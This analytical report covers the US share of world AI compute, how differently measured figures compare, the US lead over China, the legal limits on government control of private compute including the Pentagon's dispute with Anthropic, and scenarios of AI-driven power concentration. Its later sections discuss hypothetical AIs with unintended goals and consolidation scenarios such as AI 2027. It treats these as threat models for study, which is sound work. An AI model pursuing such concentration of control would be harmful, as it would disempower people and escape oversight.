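Once the leading developers account for most AI compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry produces chips. Keeping up fourfold growth would then require AI capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI were already dramatically speeding up economic growth.

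Events in 2026 have favored Anthropic and OpenAI so far. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic planned to spend around $6 billion on compute in the second quarter, nearly as much as in all of 2025. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e by the middle of the year, but leasing Colossus 1 to Anthropic left about 1.1 million for its own lab.

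### Which total each headline figure describes

"Frontier compute" can mean either the capacity leading developers use, about 6 million H100e at the end of 2025, or the computation used to train the most advanced models. "All AI compute" is the whole stock, with 20 million H100e sold by then and perhaps 16 million running. Published figures for the American lead often switch between these totals without explanation.

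Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote in June that almost three-quarters of the world's "advanced AI computing clusters" were in the United States as of May 2025. This is Epoch AI's retired cluster figure, and it is a share of the clusters' total performance, not of their number.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) write in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that the United States "controls" more than 70 percent of all AI computing operations deployed worldwide. "Controls" could refer to either where the compute is located or who owns it.

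A third kind of total counts training compute. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, adds up the computation used to train notable AI models each year and groups it by the country of the organizations that made them. The United States and China account for nearly all of it. These totals are a poor measure of who has the world's chips, because they exclude computation used for other work, such as answering questions or choosing advertisements. They also leave out models without a published estimate of training compute.

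| Figure | What it is a share of | Attributed by | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 75% (Carnegie Endowment) | Performance of known large clusters | Location | May 2025 |
| More than 70% (Patel and colleagues) | All deployed AI compute | Unclear | September 2025 |
| 72% (Epoch AI's customs estimate) | All AI compute since 2022 | Location | Mid-2026 |
| 71% (Epoch AI's ownership estimate) | All AI compute sold | Ownership, five firms only | End of 2025 |
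| 38% (from the AI Chip Users data) | All running AI compute | Use, five developers only | End of 2025 |
| Nearly all, with China (Poleg) | Training compute of notable models | Country of the developer | August 2026 |

The first four figures measure three or four different things, although all of them are between 70 and 75 percent, and one can change without the others changing. If Anthropic moved half of its work from American to Norwegian data centers, for example, the American share by location would fall, but the American share by use would stay the same.

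### How the lead over China changes when rented chips count

Chinese companies can use advanced chips without importing them by renting capacity in other countries. *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (Pilz and Khan, 2026), a December study for the Institute for Progress, projects that by the end of 2026 the United States will have about 11 times as much AI compute as China when chips are counted by where they are, but only 8.1 times as much when they are counted by who uses them. Chinese firms would be using about 670,000 B300-equivalents abroad.

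A B300-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia B300, a newer and faster chip than the H100. In Epoch AI's data, 110,000 chips of this kind at Colossus 2 count as 278,000 H100e, or about 2.5 each. At that ratio, Chinese firms would be renting about 1.7 million H100e abroad, a little over 3 percent of the 50 million the world may have at the end of the year.

The two ratios and the figure for rented capacity together imply rough totals. If *c* is the compute inside China, in millions of B300-equivalents, then 11*c* is in the United States, and US companies use 8.1 × (*c* + 0.67).

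If American companies used exactly as much compute as the United States contains, *c* would be about 1.9 and the American total about 20.6 million B300-equivalents. That is 52 million H100e, more than the whole world is likely to have. The figures make more sense if American companies also use capacity abroad. With use 10 percent above what is at home, the results are:

| | United States | China | Other countries |
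|---|---|---|---|
| By location (H100e) | 37 million | 3.4 million | 9 million |
| By use (H100e) | 41 million | 5.1 million | 4 million |
| Share by location | 75% | 7% | 18% |
| Share by use | 82% | 10% | 8% |

These totals are only illustrative. The 10 percent is an assumption, and rounding in the ratio of 11 alone could put the American total by location anywhere from 34 to 41 million H100e. But the totals fit the customs estimate for the United States well, and they suggest that Chinese firms do roughly a third of their AI computing abroad. Chinese rental is a large part of China's total but a small part of the world's.

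The estimates agree less closely for compute inside China. Epoch AI's customs estimate gives a ratio of 72 to 10, or 7.2 to 1, and China's 10 percent would have been about 3.3 million H100e by the middle of 2026. China's total could then grow by only about 0.1 million H100e in the second half of the year if it is to end at 3.4 million. Either Pilz and Khan's ratio by location or the customs estimate for China is somewhat too high.

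Pilz and Khan argue for tighter export controls, and this view could bias their figures, though it isn't obvious which way it would shift a ratio. They could cite a wide American lead as evidence that existing controls have worked, or heavy Chinese rental abroad as evidence of a gap for new controls to close.

Writers also use similar estimates to support quite different advice. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at 9 to 1 and concludes that the United States has enough of a lead to slow its AI development. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, puts it at "roughly seven times" and argues that Americans need to pull further ahead.

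### Comparing developers with developers

Pilz and Khan also compare the top five developers on each side and put the American group ahead by 10 to 1, with an 80 percent interval from 6 to 18. The ratio covers frontier compute, so it leaves out recommendation systems and ordinary cloud customers.

The ratio falls to 6.2 to 1 when measured by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from its memory. Bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can run a large model, because the chip must repeatedly read the model's internal numbers to produce an answer. Export rules have reduced the processing speed of the chips sold to China more than their bandwidth. For example, the H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's processing speed but slightly more bandwidth. China's disadvantage is therefore smaller for running models than for training them, though still large.

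Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States couldn't. If the 10 to 1 ratio between the two groups of developers had already applied at the end of 2025, the five Chinese developers together would have had about 610,000 H100e, as much as SpaceXAI, the smallest of the American five. OpenAI alone would have had nearly three times as much.

At the lower end of the interval, 6 to 1, a pooled Chinese effort would have had about 1 million H100e. That is more than SpaceXAI and about as much as Meta's laboratory, but less than the central estimate for OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. China could therefore have had a project comparable with some of the leading American ones while having less compute than the United States overall. The national ratio doesn't reflect this because it combines the compute of competing American companies.

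### Why a ratio to China isn't a share of the world

A lead of 11 to 1 sounds like more than 90 percent of the world's compute, but it would be only if no other country had any. Let *r* be the US-to-China ratio and *w* the share of world compute held by all other countries together. Then

US share = r ÷ (1 + r) × (1 − w)

If *r* is 11 and *w* is 18 percent, as in the customs estimate, the American share is 0.917 × 0.82, or 75 percent. The table shows the share for other values of *r* and *w*.

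| Other countries' share | US share at 11 to 1 | at 7 to 1 | at 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92% | 88% | 75% |
| 18% | 75% | 72% | 62% |
| 30% | 64% | 61% | 53% |
| 50% | 46% | 44% | 38% |

The American share of the world's AI compute depends far more on how much the rest of the world holds than on whether the US lead over China is 7 to 1 or 11 to 1, which changes the share by only about three or four points. If Europe, the Gulf states, Japan and others held half of the total, the United States would have no majority even with 11 times as much compute as China. If they held 30 percent, it would have a majority with only three times as much as China.

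The ratio of American to Chinese compute is also much more sensitive than the American share to errors about China. At the end of 2025, a 68 percent American share was about 13.6 million H100e, and China had nearly 1.9 million under the central estimate for smuggling, a ratio of just over 7 to 1. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, or roughly 1.4 million H100e, ended up in China. If that much had arrived by the end of 2025, and the customs data had placed the extra chips in third countries, the ratio would drop to about 5 to 1 while the American share would stay at 68 percent.

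In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from remotely using advanced chips outside China. If the rule ended all such rental and American firms took none of the capacity, the ratio of American to Chinese use in the illustration above would rise from 8.1:1 to about 12:1, but the American share would stay at 82 percent. If American firms took all of it, their share would rise only to about 85 percent.

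### Chinese models on American machines

The new rule covers Chinese companies that rent chips, but Chinese models can also reach customers through American companies. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, a commentary by Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen (2026), describes how a Chinese developer releases a model that anyone can download, and American companies such as Together AI, Baseten or Fireworks run it on American chips and charge people to use it. At least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon Bedrock, offered DeepSeek's latest model in November 2026.

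In these cases, American companies own and use the chips, which are often in the United States too. They decide which models to run and can replace a Chinese model whenever they like. DeepSeek gains users but doesn't control the chips, so it can't use them to train its next model. That is the main reason to treat these cases differently from a Chinese company renting a data center in Malaysia.

Bresnick and the two co-authors worry more about influence than control. They argue that wider use of Chinese models adds to China's soft power and brings revenue to its AI companies, even though China can't make enough advanced chips for its own market. They say American success in exporting computing infrastructure is working against the American aim of having the world adopt American models.

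No one has published an estimate of how much compute American companies use to run Chinese models. Even a large amount would not change the American share of compute by location, ownership or use. But a country can have most of the machines and still produce a much smaller share of the models that people use on them.

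## How far the US government can direct privately owned compute

American companies own most of the world's AI chips and probably do most of the computing on them, but they compete with one another, and the US government does not assign their work. Their combined share would be equivalent to a single actor's share only if the government could tell them what to run.

In peacetime, American law gives the government a great deal of power to stop someone from getting or using compute, as when the Commerce Department refuses an export license. It gives the government much less power to make an owner run particular work or hand its machines to someone who will.

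| Legal power | What it can deny | What it can command | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Chips, and some remote use, to foreign buyers | Little beyond the conditions of a license | Don't cover domestic use |
| Priority orders | Other customers' place in the queue | Early delivery of something a company already sells | The government has to pay |
| Allocation orders | Supplies to civilian customers | Possibly the use of whole data centers | Largely untested |
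| Emergency economic powers | Dealings that involve foreign property | Little inside the country | Need a foreign interest |
| Exclusion from procurement | Government business | Nothing directly | The company can refuse and lose the business |
| Seizure | Everything | Everything | Needs authority from Congress, and compensation |

### Export controls

The government uses export controls more than any other power over compute. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a license for exports of American technology and for some goods that foreign factories make with it, including chips from TSMC's plants in Taiwan. The department can change its rules without a new law, and it has changed those on China repeatedly since 2022.

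The government can attach conditions to licenses, which gives it some influence over how American companies build abroad. The Biden administration tried to use this influence in January 2025 with its AI diffusion rule. The rule would have let large American cloud companies build in most countries without separate licenses, provided they kept at least half of their AI compute in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside a group of close allies. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

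Even that rule would have governed only where companies put their chips, not what they ran on them. Export controls also apply only to exports, so they give the Commerce Department no authority over a Google data center in Iowa that does work for an American customer.

### Orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, comes closest to giving the US government a general power to command private companies. The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two powers in Title I of the act. Priority orders require a company to serve the government before other customers when the government orders something the company already sells. The Pentagon uses them regularly, including for software and IT services, and their legality is well established.

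The second power is much broader. It lets the president require a company to accept a contract and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as the president thinks necessary for national defense. The government used it to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but presidents have otherwise rarely used it. No one knows how broadly courts would let a president use it.

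The government may find compute easier to command under this law than an AI model. By default, the regulations let a company refuse an order for an item it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform. Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, so an order for chip time would be for a service they already perform. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave sell such services, and together they owned about 64 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Meta has no comparable cloud business, so it could argue that renting out the machines that run Facebook is a service it doesn't perform. Rozenshtein thinks a retrained model looks much more like a new product, which would make an order to retrain one harder to defend. Such an order might also violate the company's freedom of speech.

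Cost is another limit, because a company can normally insist on its usual terms of sale. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a new 100-megawatt data center with Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month. At the density of OpenAI's site in Abilene, such a data center holds about 125,000 H100e. The world may have 50 million H100e at the end of 2026. Half of that would fill 200 such data centers, which would cost about $40 billion a month to rent. Older chips rent for less, so this figure is too high, but Congress would still have to provide money on that scale.

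The Trump administration has used the Defense Production Act aggressively in the oil industry. In March 2026 the Department of Energy ordered Sable Offshore, a Houston oil company, to resume pumping in California immediately, overriding state regulators who had kept the pipeline shut since a spill in 2015 (Dodge and Tucker 2026, *Trump Wields Defense Production Act to Promote Fossil Fuels*). The order was a federal command to a private company, but the resistance came from the state. If the government ordered a company to hand computing capacity to a competitor, the company itself would resist.

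The government could also influence data centers through their supply of energy and grid equipment. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*, an executive order in March gave the Department of Energy the power to allocate contracts for energy needs, and presidential memoranda in April covered grid equipment and large energy projects. Officials who decide which projects get scarce transformers first can help one AI company grow faster than another. Such decisions would take months or years to change anyone's share of compute, and they wouldn't affect chips that already have power.

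*A DPA for the 21st Century*, from Georgetown's CSET, treats the Act as an important tool for securing AI hardware but suggests that allocation may be better kept for emergencies. Congress also has to keep renewing the law. When Rozenshtein wrote in February 2026, the latest extension ran only through that September.

### Emergency powers and the steel case

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 applies once the president declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The president can then block dealings in property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. The president could use this power to end a Chinese company's lease on American chips or freeze a foreign investor's stake in a data center. The act gives the president much less power over a lease between two American companies, such as Microsoft and OpenAI.

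Courts have also become warier of broad claims under the Defense Production Act. The Supreme Court recently struck down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. Rozenshtein connects that decision to the major questions doctrine, under which courts doubt that vague wording in a statute gives the executive vast authority. That doctrine would be an obstacle to a broad reading of the act.

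Seizure would give the government the most complete control over private compute, but the main precedent went against the president. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that a president's order must be authorized by an act of Congress or by the Constitution, and that neither authorized Truman's. Five years earlier, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and had decided not to.

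Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual guide to such cases. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has approved the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against the wishes of Congress. *Youngstown* therefore limits a president acting alone. It would do little to help the owners of data centers if Congress passed a law to take them over, though the Constitution would still require the government to pay the owners fair compensation.

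Congress has given presidents some seizure powers, but none clearly covers computing. The Defense Production Act originally included one, which Congress let lapse in 1953. The law on military conscription still allows the president to take over a plant whose owner refuses a mandatory order for the armed forces. That provision covers orders for articles and materials, and a court would have to decide whether computing time is either.

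### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government tested several of these powers in 2026 against Anthropic. American defense and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024. The dispute was over the use of a model, not over chips, but it is the clearest recent case of an American AI company refusing a military demand.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

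On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the designation treats Anthropic as a danger to national security, while using the Act treats it as essential.

After Anthropic refused, the administration apparently dropped its threat to use the Act, according to the legal publication Lawfare. The government instead moved to deny the company business. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

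Read literally, Hegseth's order would have cut off nearly all of Anthropic's compute. Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025 and rents mainly from Amazon and Google, which both sell cloud services to the Pentagon. If they had to choose between the military and Anthropic, Anthropic could have lost most of its compute without the government seizing any chips. The government would have had a very strong power to deny compute to an American company inside the United States.

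Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled against that order on August 27. She found that Hegseth had no authority to impose a boycott on Anthropic's other business partners. She also held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing, and misapplied the procurement law behind the designation. By then, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to models on military systems. The ruling still left the Pentagon free to choose a different supplier.

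*Youngstown* did little to support Anthropic's argument that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products, and Lin rejected that part of the company's case. The precedent restrains a president who takes over a company's property more than one who stops buying its products.

On September 25, 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to let stand a second designation of Anthropic, made under a different law. That law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets an agency exclude a supplier if someone might "manipulate" its product to deny or disrupt its use. The majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users.

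Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held a supplier can count as a risk without having a bad motive. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute covers deception and sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or be treated as a security threat.

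Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

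The strongest evidence for treating the government and the companies as one actor is how much pressure the government could apply without any power to command them. A credible threat can make companies cooperate even if it would fail in court, and most of them did cooperate. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too. The ruling may also make contractors more cautious about airing disputes publicly, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

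The outcome for Anthropic, however, suggests that the government's power over private companies has limits. The government wanted Claude without the two restrictions and didn't get it, despite an ultimatum from the secretary and an order from the president. No court ordered Anthropic to provide anything. The surviving exclusion covers the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon, so Amazon and Google can keep renting chips to Anthropic. The government also seems to have needed the model. A day after the designation became final, a senior official wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were very close to a new contract, and by August the government was discussing work with Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

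The Pentagon also has only modest leverage as a customer. Its 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years, while Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 alone was $6.8 billion. The government would have more leverage over a company that got most of its income from government contracts, but no large owner of AI compute does.

### Why the companies can't simply agree

The companies that own the American share of AI compute could also coordinate to use it as a single resource without any order from Washington. This is unlikely because they compete with each other, and it would be risky under antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

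Even limited contact between AI companies can create a legal problem. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that the companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

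The plaintiffs have a difficult case. They have to show an actual agreement, and competitors can take similar positions in public without having made one. Companies also have considerable protection when they jointly ask the government for new rules. But a company's lawyers could advise against a meeting even if they expected to win. If public statements can lead to a lawsuit, a private plan to pool chips or divide up training runs would be far riskier legally.

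Even the alleged agreement would have covered well under half of the world's AI compute. OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind together used about 5.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 32 percent of the compute running worldwide.

The government can remove part of this obstacle. Another section of the Defense Production Act allows competitors to make voluntary agreements for national defense under federal supervision, and gives them a defense against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency arranged one for medical supplies in 2020. A similar agreement on AI compute would let companies coordinate, but joining would be voluntary.

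### How one project could get half of the world's compute

The scenario *AI 2027* gives the most detailed public account of a consolidation. In August 2027, its leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, has 20 percent of the world's AI compute, American companies together have 70 percent, and China has 10 percent. The White House draws up a contingency plan to use the Defense Production Act to take the trailing companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share to 50 percent.

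In one of the scenario's two endings, the government carries out a version of this plan. That November, the president uses the Act to shut down the most advanced projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The other 20 points of the American share are left out because the chips are in small clusters, run critical services or are too hard to secure.

Legal authority plays only a small part in this scenario. According to a footnote, the companies' leaders cooperate. They don't sue, they accept token payments, and in return they and many of their staff join the merged project. If the leaders resisted, the plan would be "a huge political and legal nightmare", according to another footnote. The scenario is therefore better evidence of what a negotiated merger could achieve than of what a president could impose.

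A simple calculation shows how large a project like this could be with today's chips:

project's share of world compute = American share × fraction the project can take over

In *AI 2027* the fraction is 50 ÷ 70, or about 71 percent. The table applies this fraction to the real estimates of the American share and gives the fraction a project would need to reach half of the world's AI compute.

| Estimate of the American share | Project's share at 71 percent | Fraction needed to reach half |
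|---|---|---|
| 68% (by location, end of 2025) | 49% | 74% |
| 72% (by location, since 2022) | 51% | 69% |
| 78% (by ownership, low estimate) | 56% | 64% |
| 85% (by ownership, high estimate) | 61% | 59% |

Unifying the American share would produce only a narrow majority, unless the project also got American-owned chips abroad. The 71 percent figure may also be optimistic. The five leading developers used about 38 percent of running compute at the end of 2025, so combining everything they had would not have been enough. The government would also have had to take chips from cloud customers and from products such as search and advertising, whose owners would have strong reasons to object.

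A war would make it easier for the government to direct privately owned compute. In December 1917, eight months after the United States entered the First World War, Woodrow Wilson took over most of the country's railroads, and the government ran them as one system until 1920. The railroads had been private competitors, as cloud companies are today. Wilson relied on a law that Congress had passed the year before, and Congress then set the owners' compensation. The example shows that the American government can unify a privately owned industry within weeks, though in this case it had the support of Congress.

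Nationalization in peacetime would need a new law and a great deal of money. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gains 30 percentage points of world compute for token payments. That share would be about 15 million H100e at the end of 2026. At the $18,000 per H100e implied by the Supermicro smuggling case, the hardware alone would be worth roughly $270 billion. Used chips are worth less, and custom chips cost less to make, but owners could also claim compensation for buildings, power contracts and lost business.

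A merger of Google, Microsoft and Amazon would put about 55 percent of the world's AI compute under one owner without any seizure. The Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits mergers that may substantially reduce competition, and this would be an especially clear case. An administration that wanted the merger could decline to challenge it, but state governments and private parties could still sue. The merged company would also inherit contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and thousands of other customers, so it would not be free to use all the compute it owned.

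A single government-backed project could start with much less compute. Washington could give one developer large contracts, fast permits and first claim on new chips, and let its share grow. This route needs the least new law. If the stock grew from 50 million to 100 million H100e, a project that began with 10 percent and received half of the additions would reach 30 percent. The project could become the world's largest user of compute fairly quickly, but to hold half the stock after that doubling, it would need 90 percent of the additions.

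### American chips on foreign soil

At least 10 percent of the world's AI compute belongs to American companies but is located in other countries, judging by the gap between estimates by ownership and by location. Both the US government and the host government have authority over these chips, but only the host can send police into the data center. If the United States ordered a company to switch a foreign data center to military work and the host prohibited it, the company would have to break one country's law.

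Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, map which countries' companies and territory supply each part of the AI industry. They caution that neither where a company is headquartered nor where it operates is enough to establish government control. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the supply chain, but only one position is on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies are linked to one position, while four are on Vietnamese territory. A host country like Vietnam can interrupt foreign-owned activity on its territory, and a home country like Switzerland can influence its companies' activity abroad.

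Placing chips abroad also exposes them to the host country's enemies. During the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, the Iranian military publicly threatened AI infrastructure in the Gulf, including OpenAI's planned Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war insurance there rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. An American company that owns a data center in Abu Dhabi can lose the use of it because of a conflict that neither the company nor the Emirates controls.

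Host governments have limited leverage because existing AI chips quickly become a smaller share of the world's compute. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so a data center that a host seized at the start of that year would have had only a third of its original share by the end. The host would need new chips to keep up, and the United States could refuse to license them. A host gains more by keeping the American company as a tenant and bargaining over taxes, local access and the terms of future construction.

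No foreign country that hosts American chips could take away the American majority, because the chips inside the United States are a majority on their own. But a single American project that could take control of 71 percent of the available compute would have 49 percent of the world's total without the chips abroad, and 56 percent or more with them. Such a project might therefore need the cooperation of other governments to reach half.

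## Whether a national majority should count as crossing the threshold

No government, company or research institute seems to have set out the majority threshold as a formal rule, with a definition of the actor, a way to measure its share and a reason for choosing half. People have suggested it in informal remarks, and there are more careful arguments for similar thresholds. Whether the American majority crosses it depends on why holding more than half would be a concern.

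### Where the idea comes from

The clearest statement is in an August 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, predicted that the two companies would together control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028. The host, Dwarkesh Patel (no relation), added that most of the world's "people", measured by the work they do, would then be AIs inside two companies. Most of the world's minds would have unintended goals if those AIs did, and obedient AIs would give a few companies enormous influence. Both men were discussing companies rather than countries, and neither proposed a numerical test.

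Their forecast is possible but ambitious. Dylan Patel expects the world to add about 30 gigawatts of AI computing in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic began 2026 with nearly 4 gigawatts between them. If they took 30 percent of the additions in 2026, 45 percent in 2027 and half in 2028, they would end 2028 with about 70 gigawatts out of roughly 170, or 41 percent. Newer chips do more work per watt, which would raise their share of computing power somewhat, but the two companies would still need well over half of the new capacity in 2028 to have a majority.

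Other writers have drawn a line at half for different purposes, or have avoided numbers:

- Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, has the most careful argument for a line at half, but it concerns a country's share of world GDP.
- The forecasters behind *Europe 2031*, a set of scenarios about European AI, see half of world compute as protection. They reason that a company or country would "think twice" about cutting off a continent that had it.
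- Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, give no percentage. They call a concentration of power extreme if AI lets one actor or a small group disempower most people in a way that nobody can contest or reverse.

Stead and Hobbs also write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, but the three companies' combined share is about 55 percent in Epoch AI's ownership data.

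### Why more than half?

An actor with 30 percent of the world's compute may be the largest holder and still have less than its rivals combined. An actor with more than half has more than any coalition of the others. If everyone gets the same amount of work out of a chip, it can also run more AI labor than everyone else combined.

The line moves if some actors use their chips better than others. Let *s* be an actor's share of compute and *e* the work it gets from each unit, relative to everyone else. Then

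share of AI labor = s × e ÷ (s × e + 1 − s)

An actor with a share *s* of the world's compute, and methods *e* times as efficient as everyone else's, has a majority of AI labor when *s* is above 1 ÷ (1 + *e*). Dwarkesh Patel estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), a CNAS report, cites a halving every eight months, which is nearly the same rate. An actor whose methods were a year ahead would have an *e* of about 3, so it would need about a quarter of the world's compute. With a six-month lead it would need 37 percent, and with a one-year lag it would need 75 percent.

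Leads of up to a year are realistic. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* says the big companies in both the United States and China are within a year or so of one another because research methods leak. A leading developer could therefore have a majority of AI labor with anywhere from a quarter to half of the world's compute, and would need the full half only if everyone's software were equally good.

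### Why a lead might grow

A majority of AI labor matters more if it leads to lasting power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an advantage large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". Davidson asks whether a country could gain one through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone.

Under ordinary exponential growth, two economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size forever. Davidson argues that advanced AI could change this, because a country could spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as an economy got bigger. A simple version of such growth is

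output at time t = Y ÷ (1 − k × Y × t)

where *Y* is output at the start and *k* is a constant. Suppose one country begins with 60 percent of world output and everyone else, trading as a single bloc, has 40. By the time the bloc has doubled, the country has quadrupled and has 75 percent of the total. When the bloc has grown two and a half times, the country has grown tenfold and has 86 percent.

The threshold in this model is half of world output because smaller economies that trade with each other can grow as if they were a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world GDP, so it would fall behind if the countries producing the other three-quarters traded freely among themselves. Davidson thinks AI could raise the US share above half, since Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution.

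But technology spreads, and copying is easier than inventing. Davidson considers this the most serious objection and concludes that the leader could outgrow the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. He calls the whole argument speculative.

Applied to compute, the reasoning needs several things to be true at once:

- AI does enough of the world's work for a majority of AI labor to matter.
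- The holder gets about as much work from each chip as others do.
- An early lead grows, and others can't close it by copying.
- One decision-maker chooses what the chips do.

The last assumption matters most. If ten competing companies each have 7 percent of the world's compute, they have 70 percent between them, but none can outproduce everyone else combined.

### The case for counting a country as one actor

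Davidson points out that a country has a government that can stop its parts from breaking away. This answers a puzzle about majorities: if 51 people out of 100 could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25, and anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join. An alliance has that problem, but a country has courts and police to prevent it. American companies also share one set of tax laws, export rules and security agencies.

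A crisis could also turn many decision-makers into one within months. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* describes a fictional scenario in which an American company automates AI research in 2029, with competitors, including some in China, only months behind. The US government fears that China will overtake it, so it puts all American AI development under a council of officials and company executives. By 2032, the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. In this scenario, fear of a rival is enough to unify the industry without a prior law. A real government would face legal and financial obstacles, but Congress could remove most of them in a war.

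For other countries, the division of compute among American companies may matter less than the companies' shared nationality. Fortune (2026) describes most of the world as dependent on whoever wins the contest for AI infrastructure, and adds, "There is no antitrust mechanism for countries." If the US government bans AI exports to a country, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all have to obey. The government can therefore use the whole American share to deny others compute, even though it can't choose how that compute is used.

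A state is also more likely than a company to turn a lead in compute into lasting dominance. Davidson thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but still finds it "strikingly plausible". States have armies and can tax and borrow on a scale that no company can. Dylan Patel expects AI capital spending of about $2 trillion in 2027, while the leading developers' revenue would be in the hundreds of billions. A company approaching half of the world's compute would depend on lenders and suppliers, and a government could stop it at any point.

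*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on a role-playing game about AI competition, finds that power over AI's future lies with very few companies and the states that directly govern them. That supports paying attention to countries, but it doesn't justify treating a government and its companies as one actor.

### Rival firms, courts and elections

Competition between American companies reduces the country's power as well as dividing it. Davidson gives the example of American AIs that tell German workers how to build better robots in existing German factories. A single American AI company could charge a monopoly price and keep most of the profit. If several companies competed to sell the same advice, the German manufacturers might keep most of the profit instead. The robots would be in Germany either way. The same share of compute therefore gives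 the United States much less power when competing companies own it than when one company does.

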